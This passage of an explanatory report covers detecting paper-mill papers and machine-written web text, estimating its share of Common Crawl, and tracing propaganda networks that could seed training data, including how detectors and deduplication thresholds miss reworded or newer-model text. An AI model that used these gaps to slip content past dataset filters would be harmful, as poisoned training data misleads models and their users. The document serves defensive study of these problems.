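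The same interview describes two cases that look less like carelessness. In one cancer paper, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were invented. In another journal, the same two names appeared in a single year on 11 papers in several unrelated fields, and those papers contained 15 invented references in total. The second case is more suggestive because the pattern of authorship is also implausible. Topaz doesn't claim to know the cause, but says that language models, mills and weak checking by journals probably reinforce each other.

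Fake references may not remain a useful signal. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were fake, and found that recent models rarely invent references, though some still do. Fake references already in print will remain, since 98.4% of the affected papers in Topaz's audit had received no correction or retraction. But mills that start using newer models will probably stop adding new ones, just as switching to a language model eliminated tortured phrases.

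### Combining seven kinds of signal

Since a single anomaly can have an innocent cause, it makes sense to look for papers with several anomalies. *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* tested this idea on medical AI papers, about a third of which had been retracted. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they published their plan before the analysis.

Given one retracted paper and one other paper at random, the combined classifier ranked the retracted one as more suspicious 91.6% of the time. The supplement lists how heavily the classifier relied on each feature. These weights are added up below by kind of signal.

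| Kind of signal | What it measured | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Marks of AI text | Word length, variety of words, evenness of sentences | 0.28 |
| Citations | Number of references, authors and countries | 0.24 |
| Formulaic structure | Variety of vocabulary, fit to a standard abstract | 0.21 |
| Co-authorship | Authors and groups who recur across papers | 0.10 |
| Similarity between papers | Shared wording in abstracts | 0.06 |
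| Tortured phrases | Known phrases in the abstract | 0 |
| Geography | Authors' countries | Left out of the main version |

The researchers had planned to give tortured phrases the highest weight of any feature, but the abstracts contained almost none, so they were of no use to the classifier. The citation signal counted references without checking what they were or who had written them, so the study did not test citation rings or irrelevant references as signals.

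The weights don't show how well each signal would work alone, since a feature can get a weight of zero when another carries the same information. The supplement does report how two additions changed *average precision*, which is precision averaged over every possible cut-off. Features from the papers' full text raised it from 0.859 to 0.899, and geography raised it from 0.858 to 0.919. The second gain is unwelcome because a classifier that does better when it is given authors' countries may be relying on nationality.

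The larger problem is that Hindawi's mass retractions dominate the data. The collection included 729 papers from Hindawi journals, and 713 of them were retracted, so a program could do well by recognising Hindawi papers. When the researchers removed these papers and retrained the classifier, average precision fell from 0.858 to 0.437. Part of that fall occurred because only 7.4% of the remaining papers were retracted, and precision drops when targets are rare. The other measure, which doesn't depend on rarity, fell less, from 91.6% to 83.9%. The classifier had learned something beyond Hindawi's house style, but a user would see many more false alarms.

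Some of its flags are hard to believe. It flagged 40% of a small sample from *Radiology* and 36% from *The Lancet Digital Health*, journals with no retractions in the collection. It flagged 22% from PLOS ONE, which had 14 retractions.

The results on author groups are more useful. The researchers found 20 tight groups of people who published together. Journals had retracted no papers from 15 of these groups, so working repeatedly with the same colleagues is no sign of fraud. In the other five groups, journals had retracted 37 of 39 papers. An investigator who has one confirmed case can therefore learn a great deal from its authors' other papers, although journals may have found many of these 37 by checking those same authors' work.

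Papers retracted for faked peer review had the densest links between co-authors, while those with AI-generated content stood out for their stock wording. This difference is probably the best argument for combining signals, because a mill that removes one trace may leave another.

### The records behind these methods

All of these methods rely on records that scientific publishing produces for its own purposes, such as author lists and numbered references. Public databases list most works that a paper could legitimately cite, and Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of references in their first pass. Some journals also name a paper's editor. Investigators can use retractions and PubPeer comments to choose which papers to start from.

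The records are less complete than they look. Authors' names are ambiguous without ORCID, a system of personal identifiers for researchers. Richardson and colleagues could not obtain an identifier for 91.2% of PLOS ONE's authors, so their test for authors who favoured suspect editors covered fewer than one in ten. Few publishers both name their editors and allow bulk downloads, and a publisher that kept its editors' names private would have seemed to have less of a problem. PLOS says that its openness is part of the reason it appears in the study, and that the problem affects the whole industry.

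Records can also be false. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, describes forged papers with a fake journal number and a fake index identifier. Richardson and colleagues suspect that 17 of the journals on ARDA's list were "hijacked", meaning a mill had taken over a once legitimate journal. An identifier helps only if someone checks it against a register the mill doesn't control.

Retractions are the most valuable record, and the open web has nothing comparable, but they are slow and incomplete. Retraction Watch reports the researchers' estimate that journals had retracted 28.7% of suspected mill papers, based on data up to 2020, and that only about a quarter will ever be retracted. The rest remain in the literature unlabeled, and a classifier trained on retractions may learn to treat them as genuine.

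## Recognising machine-written text on the web

The web lacks the records that journals keep, so a search of the whole web has to begin with wording. Detectors of machine-written text have one advantage over the classifier for cancer papers, because anyone can get examples by asking a model to write them.

### How detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Text written by a model tends to be more predictable to other models than text written by people. The usual measure is *log-perplexity*, the average surprise per token. It resembles the score that Maiti and colleagues gave to tortured phrases, but the sign is reversed and the model sees only the text before each token.

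How predictable a text is also depends on its subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, that combination of words is improbable, so a detector that relies on predictability classifies the paragraph as human-written.

Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. Both models read the text and predict each next token, and the program works out how surprising one model's predictions would be to the other. This *cross-perplexity* is high for a strange subject and low for a routine one. The score is a ratio:

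Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity of the two models

Human text has an average Binoculars score of about 1, and text scoring below about 0.9 is classified as machine-written. The capybara paragraph had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above average even for human text. But dividing that by its log cross-perplexity of about 3.0 gave a score of 0.73, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written.

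The method needs no examples of machine writing. In the original tests, it caught over 90% of the text from ChatGPT and similar models while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text. However, it measures whether a similar model could have produced the text, so it can also flag famous documents that models can recite. It classified three of eleven famous texts as machine-written, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. Hans and colleagues call this undesirable in a filter for training data.

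The other main kind of detector learns from labelled examples. The best known is Pangram, a commercial product whose maker has also released smaller open models. One of these is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to sort English text into human, machine-edited and machine-written. A trained detector can pick up writing habits unrelated to predictability, but it can also pick up quirks of how its training examples were collected.

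A third, more recent option is to ask a leading chatbot model whether a text is machine-written. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave ten models a prompt and one document at a time from a collection of about 36,000. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. In 2024, by contrast, GPT-4o judged prose correctly only 55% of the time on a smaller sample, where guessing would score 50%.

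Those false-alarm figures come from clean text. Desai and colleagues excluded text in other languages and messy web data, such as machine-translated spam, because they couldn't be sure that people had written it. That was sensible for their purpose, but a web crawl contains many such pages.

Older detectors also catch far fewer machine-written documents when they are set to raise few false alarms. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, set the detector Binoculars to flag 0.1% of human text and ran it on a benchmark of reviews, news, recipes and forum posts. It missed about half of the machine-written documents overall, and about a quarter of those that had not been altered to test its robustness.

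### Estimating the share across the web

A detector with known error rates can still measure how common machine writing is, even if it misclassifies many individual pages. Visokay and colleagues did this with 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They sampled websites by PageRank, a score that is high for sites that many other well-linked sites link to. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of what Common Crawl captures.

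The researchers ran the open Pangram model on every page and Binoculars on pages containing English. To measure false alarms, they used 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost no web text was machine-written, so nearly every flag was a mistake. They had set the Pangram model to flag 1% of human text in benchmarks, but on these pages it flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those mixing English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Binoculars flagged about 3% of each group. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, but it cost too much to run on the full sample.

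In simplified form, the correction is the same one that converts flagged cancer papers into an estimate of mill papers.

Suppose the Pangram model flags 27% of English-only pages as machine-written. With a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the true share is (27 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5), or 33%. In the full statistical model, the error rates can vary by language, and the false-positive rate can also vary by site type and page length.

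| Pages in August 2026 | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| All eligible pages | about 24% |
| Best-connected sites | 11.6% |
| Least-connected sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

The overall share of machine-written text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year. Nearly four fifths of the growth since late 2021 came from the two least-connected groups of sites, the small businesses, local organisations and personal pages that make up 99% of domains. Differences in language, page length and type of address explain almost none of the gap between well-connected and poorly connected sites.

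Visokay and colleagues estimate the overall share at 22.9% to 24.4%, a range that is probably too narrow. In benchmarks, the open Pangram model's sensitivity to text with any machine involvement ranged from 66% to 100%. In the simplified example, the same number of flags would imply a share of 37% at the lowest sensitivity and 24% at the highest. The researchers had no labelled machine-written pages from the web, and they acknowledge that they must rely on an assumption to separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the amount of machine writing. If the detector misses more text from newer models than they assumed, the true share is higher than their estimate.

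According to the researchers' fitted model, the second detector, Binoculars, flagged machine-written web pages hardly more often than human ones, despite its good benchmark scores, so the estimate rests almost entirely on the other detector. Even so, the estimate's broad pattern is hard to explain as detector error, because the same detector ran on every page and the corrected share of machine-written pages was close to zero before language models became widely available.

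If the usual proportion of the August 2026 snapshot was eligible, it held roughly 300 million pages with machine-written or machine-edited text. That is far too many for machine writing to distinguish a campaign from other pages. A new propaganda site would also normally start among the least-connected sites, where such text is most common and therefore least distinctive.

### Judging a site by fifteen pages

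Campaigns such as Pravda publish many pages on each of their sites, which gives a detector more text to analyse. DeGenTWeb, a method developed by He and Govindan, is based on the idea that if one source wrote most of a site, a detector's correct verdicts will eventually outnumber its mistakes.

1. Extract the main text of each page and keep English pages with at least 200 tokens.
2. Apply the quality rules of Dolma, an open training dataset, to remove lists, repetition and other text that isn't prose.
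3. Drop pages that share more than half of their content with other pages on the same site.
4. Score 15 of the remaining pages with Binoculars.
5. Take the nine scores that divide the pages' scores into tenths, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and give them to a simple classifier.

The nine numbers describe the spread of scores across the site, so one odd page can't determine how the site is classified. The classifier has only ten adjustable values and was trained on a few thousand sites.

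The researchers needed websites of known origin to test the method. They took 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had archived in 2014, long before chatbots, and made machine-written versions of 1,172 of them. A language model summarised each original page, then wrote a new main text from the summary alone, and the layout was kept the same.

| Method | Human sites wrongly flagged | Machine-written sites missed |
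|---|---|---|
| One page per site, all page filters | 0.70% | 15.2% |
| 15 pages, English filter only | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| 15 pages, all page filters | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The choice of pages mattered as much as the number read. With fifteen poorly chosen pages per site, the method missed nearly as many machine-written sites as it did with one well-chosen page, and it wrongly flagged more human ones. He and Govindan inspected 20 human sites that the method had flagged and found two main causes. Some sites hosted text that models have memorised, such as the Bible. Others, such as a Hewlett-Packard shop, had disclaimers and footers left in the extracted text.

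Coverage is a more serious limit than these errors. Of almost 1.3 million sites sampled from Common Crawl, only 117,069, or 9%, had 15 suitable pages. The method can't classify the rest, and it doesn't assess text that a campaign places on other people's sites.

Among the sites that could be judged, 2.0% of those first archived in late 2022 consisted mostly of machine-written text, compared with 25.0% of those from early 2025 and 20.9% of those from early 2026. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24% of pages is not directly comparable, because it includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited.

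Comparing a site with its own past avoids some of the problems caused by templates and subject matter. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with several pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 4,774 of them, or 14%, the scores had moved clearly towards machine writing. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, an average of only 334 sites showed such a shift. An investigator could use this method to find abandoned sites that somebody has revived, but it would also flag legitimate sites, such as a dentist's, whose owners have started using a chatbot.

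### Why newer models get through

The researchers developed the method in mid-2025, when it recognised nearly all the test sites they had made with Wix, a commercial website builder. Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, and the method failed completely on new Wix sites. The researchers then generated seven more test sites with each of nine models released in 2026.

| Test sites | Missed by the method |
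|---|---|
| 45 Wix sites from 2025 | 2.2% |
| 67 Wix sites from September 2026 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0–29% |

The typical page on the new Wix sites scored 0.97, which is normal for a human writer, compared with 0.86 on the old ones. Wix presumably changed its models for commercial reasons and not to escape detection, so a campaign that uses a current model would get past this detector without trying to. The detector's failure probably also explains the lower measured share of machine-written sites after mid-2025, which He and Govindan suspect reflects newer models rather than a return to human writing.

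Binoculars normally uses a pair of 7-billion-parameter Falcon models from 2023. Replacing them with newer models has given poor results so far. Cui and colleagues found that Binoculars caught about 1% of the machine-written text in their benchmark when it used a pair of 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 models, compared with about half when it used the Falcon pair. Visokay and colleagues tried a newer pair from the Qwen family and dropped it because it performed poorly. Neither team tested whether a newer pair does better specifically on text from 2026 models.

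Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 texts in a test by He and Govindan, which used 660 posts from the new Wix sites and 660 human pages from 2014. No single cut-off on the Binoculars score could have classified more than 62.5% of them correctly. This is strong evidence that current models still leave recognisable traces in their writing, and that Binoculars failed because of the way it looks for them.

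Pangram costs far more than Binoculars. Classifying 100,000 sites cost about $300 with Binoculars and would cost over $100,000 with Pangram. Classifying 15 pages from each of the 33 million domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot would cost about $100,000 with Binoculars and over $33 million with Pangram. A large AI company could afford to use Pangram at that scale if it thought the problem serious enough, but few other dataset builders could.

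Prices are also falling. Desai and colleagues report that prompting GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at list price. Prompting GPT-6.1 Sol still costs more than a hundred times as much per page as running Binoculars.

### Formatting mistaken for style

A detector can score highly on a benchmark without having learned anything about writing. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten sets of scientific texts that researchers use to test detectors. They built a simple classifier that ignored the words themselves and used only 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation frequency. It scored between 0.83 and nearly 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

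In three of the sets, all preprint abstracts, most of this success came from formatting. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, typically after 76 characters, while the machine-written ones had no line breaks. In one set, a rule that looks for a double space anywhere in the text is 99% accurate.

Some detectors learn incidental features of a text, such as its formatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of machine-written abstracts but left the words the same. On the preprint datasets, this made one widely used public detector reverse between 42% and 58% of its correct decisions, after allowing for the effect of a neutral edit. Another detector, RADAR, was almost unaffected.

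The researchers also trained a detector on the preprint abstracts and tested it on four sets without this flaw. The detector scored 0.33, no better than a program that always gives the same answer. When they standardised the formatting before training, the average score rose to 0.65.

Some of the difference between human and machine writing is real. Three of the ten sets had no useful formatting differences, yet a classifier that counted words and word pairs still separated the two classes almost perfectly. The study covers only English scientific text, but there are even more ways to make the same mistake with web data, because it passes through many templates and extraction tools. The false alarms that Visokay and colleagues found clustered on particular websites look like an example of this mistake. DeGenTWeb's test set guards against it well by pairing human pages with machine-written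 versions that have the same layout and go through the same extraction.

The wording of the prompt can also change a text's score. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had models write Russian texts on 45 tasks, with several versions of the instructions for each task. All four of his detection procedures gave different scores depending on the instructions, even when the model and task were the same. Three gave scores that were less machine-like for one version, while the fourth gave scores that were more machine-like for it. The source of each document was also enough to separate the human texts from the machine-written ones, so a classifier could have succeeded without learning anything about style. This is one independent researcher's study of one small corpus, but it suggests caution when comparing scores between pages that people produced for different purposes.

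### Written by a model, or edited by one

Detectors differ in how they classify text that a person drafted and a model improved. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used label any text a model has processed as machine prose. The lightest edits in one benchmark changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only when the changes pass a threshold. Visokay and colleagues include edited pages in their 24%, while DeGenTWeb's designers tried to exclude them.

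A training-data filter could remove a disproportionate amount of text by people writing in a second language. Hans and colleagues cite earlier work in which commercial detectors flagged between 48% and 76% of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Their detector, Binoculars, did much better on a similar collection, correctly classifying 99.67% of the essays both before and after their grammar was corrected.

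Human editing can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that professional language editing of academic papers shifts scores, and that heavier editing shifts them more. Some detectors rate the edited text as more likely to be human-written, and others rate it as more likely to be machine-written.

Word choice is one way to identify machine-edited text, though it doesn't show who requested the editing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in machine-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. The paper's 14 general measures of style don't capture these patterns, but a detector that uses the words themselves can.

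Desai and colleagues asked leading models to judge separately who wrote a text and who came up with its ideas. Three of the best were right about the ideas 89% to 90% of the time. If that accuracy holds on web pages, a dataset builder could keep a person's argument that a model had polished and treat a wholly generated article differently. But judging the source of the ideas would not identify a propagandist who supplies the claim and has a model write the text, because the ideas are human.

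### Weak results outside English

Detectors perform much worse in other languages. On a benchmark covering eight languages besides English, Visokay and colleagues measured these sensitivities:

| Detector | Machine-written text caught, languages other than English |
|---|---|
| Pangram 4 (commercial) | 70.8% |
| Pangram, open 3-billion-parameter model | 36.3% |
| Binoculars with Falcon models | 15.1% |
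| Pangram, smaller open model | 0.5% |

The machine-written texts in this benchmark came from models of around 2023, so results on current writing could be worse. More than half of the non-English pages in the web sample were in languages that the researchers' validation sets didn't cover. Their 17% estimate for non-English pages is therefore much less certain than their English estimate, and it doesn't describe any particular language.

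Hans and colleagues had already seen the same weakness in Bulgarian, Urdu, Russian and Arabic. Binoculars rarely classified human text in these languages as machine-written, but it classified much of the machine-written text as human. The researchers suspected that the underlying Falcon models handled these languages poorly and that better multilingual models would help.

Machine-translated text can also be harder to detect. Kirichenko cites an earlier Russian study in which a detector was 99% accurate on freely generated text but only 62% accurate on machine translations. A translated article keeps its original author's choices, so it may contain less of a model's own style. Such a detector would therefore be most likely to miss operations like the Pravda network, which probably relies on machine translation.

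Detection is weakest in languages with little text online, where a campaign might have the most effect. A dataset builder who relied on current detectors that take little compute would protect English best and leave smaller languages almost unprotected.

### What a label leaves open

Even a good detector can show only that a language model probably wrote or edited a text, and individual cases can remain unresolved. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the case was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote about it. A site with 15 consistent pages provides better evidence than one story, but still only about whether a language model wrote or edited the text.

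Machine authorship is weak evidence of motive. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind about 80% of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 60% of the others. Many of the machine-written sites belong to plumbers, clinics and software firms that want a fuller website. Machine authorship also does not show that a page is false. A model can write an accurate guide to boiler repair and an invented report about Ukraine in the same style.

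Style can show, to a degree, that many pages have a common origin. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts that Desai and colleagues generated with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On texts from eight other developers' models, no model they tested was right more than 35% of the time, and most mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's. However, a shared model is not evidence of a shared operator, and neither is the recurring name Elena Vasquez.

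Identifying a human writer is closer to what an investigator needs. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. But this depends on the model having read a lot by the same person. When tested on 91 stories by unfamiliar writers, Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the writers. The method might identify a prominent propagandist who writes under several names, but it would not identify an anonymous contractor who leaves the writing to a model.

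To link sites to one another, investigators need evidence that remains when the wording changes. For example, He and Govindan found that some machine-written sites shared advertising accounts and distinctive software.

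## Tracing shared templates and shared owners on the web

Paper-mill investigators link papers through records that journals keep, such as reference lists and author names. Websites have rough counterparts to these records, but each is weaker evidence than the journal record it resembles.

| In a journal | On the web | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| References | Hyperlinks | No editor checks them, and many are adverts, menus or comments |
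| Authors | Domain records and advertising accounts | Many sites have no such account, and some firms put theirs on clients' sites |
| Duplicated figures | Duplicated passages | Reprinting text is normal, so a match doesn't imply deceit |
| Bursts of submissions | Bursts of publication | Page dates are unreliable, and real events cause bursts too |

The editor who accepted a paper was one of the most useful connections between mill papers, but web pages have no equivalent. Links and account numbers are also in a page's code, most of which text extraction removes, so a dataset builder has to go back to the saved pages to trace them.

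### Why deduplication misses templates

Duplicated passages seem to be the easiest signal to carry over, because dataset builders already search for repeated text. Most use MinHash to estimate the Jaccard index, which here compares sets of word sequences instead of reference lists. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) uses five-word sequences and targets documents that are at least 75% similar.

Suppose a campaign publishes a 200-word article, then republishes it with every tenth word changed, starting with the fifth. The changed words might be names, towns or figures.

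1. Each version contains 196 five-word sequences (200 − 5 + 1).
2. Each changed word belongs to five of them, so 20 changes break 100 sequences and leave 96 intact.
3. The two versions together contain 96 shared sequences and 100 that are unique to each, or 296 in all.

96 ÷ 296 ≈ 0.32

If the changes fall on words 10, 20 and so on up to 200, the result is 0.34, because the last word belongs to only one sequence. Either way, two texts that share 90% of their words score less than half the similarity FineWeb's filter is set to detect.

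MinHash would almost never notice this pair. It summarises each document as a set of numbers, and the chance that any one number matches equals the overlap between the documents. FineWeb arranges 112 of these numbers in 14 groups of eight, and two documents can match only if a whole group agrees. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a Somali dataset, gives the general formula for *b* groups of *r* numbers and an overlap of *s*:

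chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With FineWeb's settings, the chance is 77% for documents with an overlap of 0.75 and about 0.2% for the pair in the example.

Shorter sequences help, but not enough to remove the example pair. *SomaliWeb v1* uses three-word sequences and smaller groups. With those settings, the pair would have an overlap of 0.53, and the program would select it for exact comparison about three quarters of the time. It would then keep both versions, because it removes only documents with an overlap of at least 0.80. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) also uses 0.80, on multilingual data, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 0.95 between training documents. The Beam report warns that a short question inside a much longer document can also score low. A comment planted under somebody else's article could score low for the same reason.

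Builders have good reasons to set these thresholds high. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) lists reprinted articles and templated content among the duplicates in Common Crawl, and much of this is presumably innocent. Removing more duplicates can also make a dataset worse. When FineWeb's developers deduplicated across all 96 of their snapshots at once, a model trained on the pages kept from one 2013 snapshot performed worse than a model trained on the pages removed from it. The kept pages contained more adverts and lists of keywords.

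Even close copies can get through a very large pipeline. The *Olmo 3* pipeline split its documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. If pages went into the parts at random, a thousand near-identical pages would leave about 32 copies instead of one.

Deduplication usually destroys evidence too, because it keeps one page from each cluster of copies and discards the cluster's size. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a dataset of European Portuguese, instead records cluster sizes and includes weights that let builders repeat widely copied text more often in training. Its developers cap the weight of very large clusters, which they take as a sign of spam or boilerplate. An investigator could use the sizes to find heavily copied text. But a campaign whose clusters stayed below the cap would gain influence in any model trained using the dataset's weights.

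### Matching by structure and by meaning

A program can look for templates by comparing grammar instead of words. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective, and searches for sequences of four to eight parts of speech that recur often. If every replacement word in the 200-word example were the same part of speech as the original, the two versions would have identical structures and an overlap of 1.

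Matching by grammatical structure can mislead because unrelated sentences often share one. "The new vaccine caused severe illness" and "The old bridge posed grave danger" have exactly the same structure. A recurring structure, like the recurring name Elena Vasquez, may show only that the same model wrote the texts. Structural matching can also miss a thorough paraphrase, which changes the grammar along with the words.

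Matching by meaning avoids that problem. A small neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some of these networks cover several languages and give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings.

The best test of this method comes from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) collected over a million messages from 195 public channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. It added fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, with posts written by a language model, and measured how well five signals separated the campaign from the real channels. A score of 1 means that every campaign channel ranked above every real one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

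| Signal | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared web links | Same link in the posts: 1 | No links: no better than chance |
| Posting at the same moment | Synchronised posts: 0.95–0.97 | Staggered posts: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded posts with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Small campaigns: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

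Matching by meaning (last row) found every busy campaign, including those that mixed English and Russian, which is encouraging. But the score of 0.87 is less useful than it looks, because in the quiet campaigns an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. The test was also much easier than a search of the web, since ten of the about 200 channels, or one in twenty, belonged to the campaign.

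When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign, it also flagged 17% of real channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same state outlets were most at risk. The detector flagged about 30% of the channels on "alternative geopolitics" and of those that compile open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels.

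On the web, news agency copy would cause the same trouble on a larger scale, because hundreds of newspapers print or lightly edit the same report. Legal and official text is another source of false matches. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) grouped official decisions by their embeddings and tested whether the central document in each group followed a template. The researchers found more templates when they divided the documents into smaller groups. Product pages are probably worse still, since shops that sell the same kettle all describe it, often in the manufacturer's words.

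Scale makes this harder. After deduplication, Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion documents, which form about 47 billion billion pairs. Fast search methods avoid comparing most pairs, but each document must still go through a neural network first, which takes far more computation than counting word sequences. Even if only one pair in a trillion matched by accident, there would be about 47 million false matches.

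Sorting documents into groups and comparing them only within each group takes less computation. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) does this to remove templated articles from Wikipedias in South Slavic languages, though it compares wording, not meaning. If a group holds 10,000 pages about one provincial election, there are only about 50 million pairs to compare. An investigator would have to know which subjects to check, but could start with those that have little coverage in training data.

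Matching by meaning may also get harder as more of the web becomes machine-written. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated Telegram with a language model writing the ordinary channels as well as the campaign ones. The typical ordinary channel's similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data, and the meaning detector's score fell from 1 to about 0.6. The simulation exaggerates the problem because one model wrote everything, while real websites have many human writers and use several models. The simulated campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than the real ones, which weakened the signal.

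### Repeated sentences in a real campaign

In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied CopyCop, a pro-Russian network that uses language models and that investigators had already exposed. They compared 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites in the network with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 French press sources. After they removed exact duplicates, nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles.

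The difference is good evidence about the collection as a whole, but a poor way to judge single articles. A filter based on it would miss nine in ten of the campaign's articles. If one page in a thousand belonged to such a campaign, only about 0.4% of the pages the filter flagged would come from one.

The campaign's operators also left clearer evidence through carelessness. Icard and colleagues found traces of the instructions to the language model on 50 of the 84 sites. Some articles were presented as the work of an expert with over 30 years of experience, and others included comments on the source article. One included a full checklist that marked as done the instructions to condemn the French president, present Vladimir Putin favourably and remove references to other media. Some of the traces are weaker, such as stray English phrases, and the researchers used a model to find them without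 checking its results against human judgement. A leaked checklist is nearly conclusive evidence, but it is as easy to remove as a chatbot's button label in a scientific paper.

The instruction about other media points to a difference from paper mills, which add references because their clients want citations. This campaign's operators had an incentive to hide where their stories came from, and only 11% of the sentences in their articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in the press. A method that looks for odd citations has little to examine in a campaign that rarely cites anyone.

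### Bursts of publication

Mill papers linked by shared images tended to appear at around the same time, and propaganda sites can also appear in bursts. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) used domain records to show that 28 new Pravda subdomains appeared between 3 December 2024 and 8 January 2025, with content in languages including Welsh, Basque and Galician. These sites were openly connected because a subdomain is part of an existing domain. The links would be less obvious if an operator registered an unrelated domain for each site.

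The dates on web pages are a poor substitute for a journal's submission dates. Publishers can give a false date, and the software that reads dates makes mistakes. He and Govindan discarded 2.5% of pages because the date was plainly wrong, for example later than the day Common Crawl saved the page. An archive's own dates are more trustworthy, but they show when a crawler visited the page, not when it was published.

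A burst is also weak evidence of a campaign. Among established sites in Bing's search results, He and Govindan found that the typical machine-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before, while the number fell for other sites. Any business that starts using a chatbot for its blog could show the same rise. News causes bursts too. On the first day of the Iran–Israel war in June 2025, the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis followed posted about ten times their usual number of messages on the region.

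### Shared accounts and shared code

Advertising accounts can help link websites to the people behind them. A site that shows adverts through Google's AdSense service includes its account number in the page's code so that Google knows whom to pay. If two sites have the same number, the same person or company receives the money from both.

*Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) looked for Google's publisher ID numbers on 962,000 popular websites. About 10% of the sites had an AdSense number, and 52% had one from Google Analytics, a service that counts visitors. Analytics numbers may be more useful against propaganda, because the owner of a site with no adverts may still want to know who reads it. The paper cites an earlier investigation that used Analytics numbers to find evidence of a pro-Kremlin campaign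 run across several sites with the same owner.

Sites can also share a number without sharing an owner. Some firms manage advertising or traffic for other people's sites and require clients to include the firm's number, so matching by number joined thousands of unrelated sites into single groups. Papadogiannakis and colleagues excluded these firms and kept only the strongest 5% of the remaining connections, which left about 11,000 sites in 2,369 groups, most of them pairs. Such strict rules limit false matches, but no rule based on shared numbers can connect sites whose owner opens a new account for each one.

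Researchers He and Govindan applied the method to machine-written sites. They found 2,093 sites, some of them machine-written, with an AdSense number or an affiliate tag, which earns the site a commission on sales. Of these, 256 shared their number or tag with at least one other site. Machine-written sites were about twice as likely as others to share an AdSense number (17.3% compared with 8.8%).

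The largest group was 18 machine-written sites that shared one AdSense account and had more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributed every article to a single invented author with a generated portrait. Their combined post count is about seven times the number of pages from Pravda's English site that DFRLab found in Common Crawl. Nobody has counted how many of the posts Common Crawl captured, but one owner seeking advertising income can evidently publish on the scale of a state-aligned operation.

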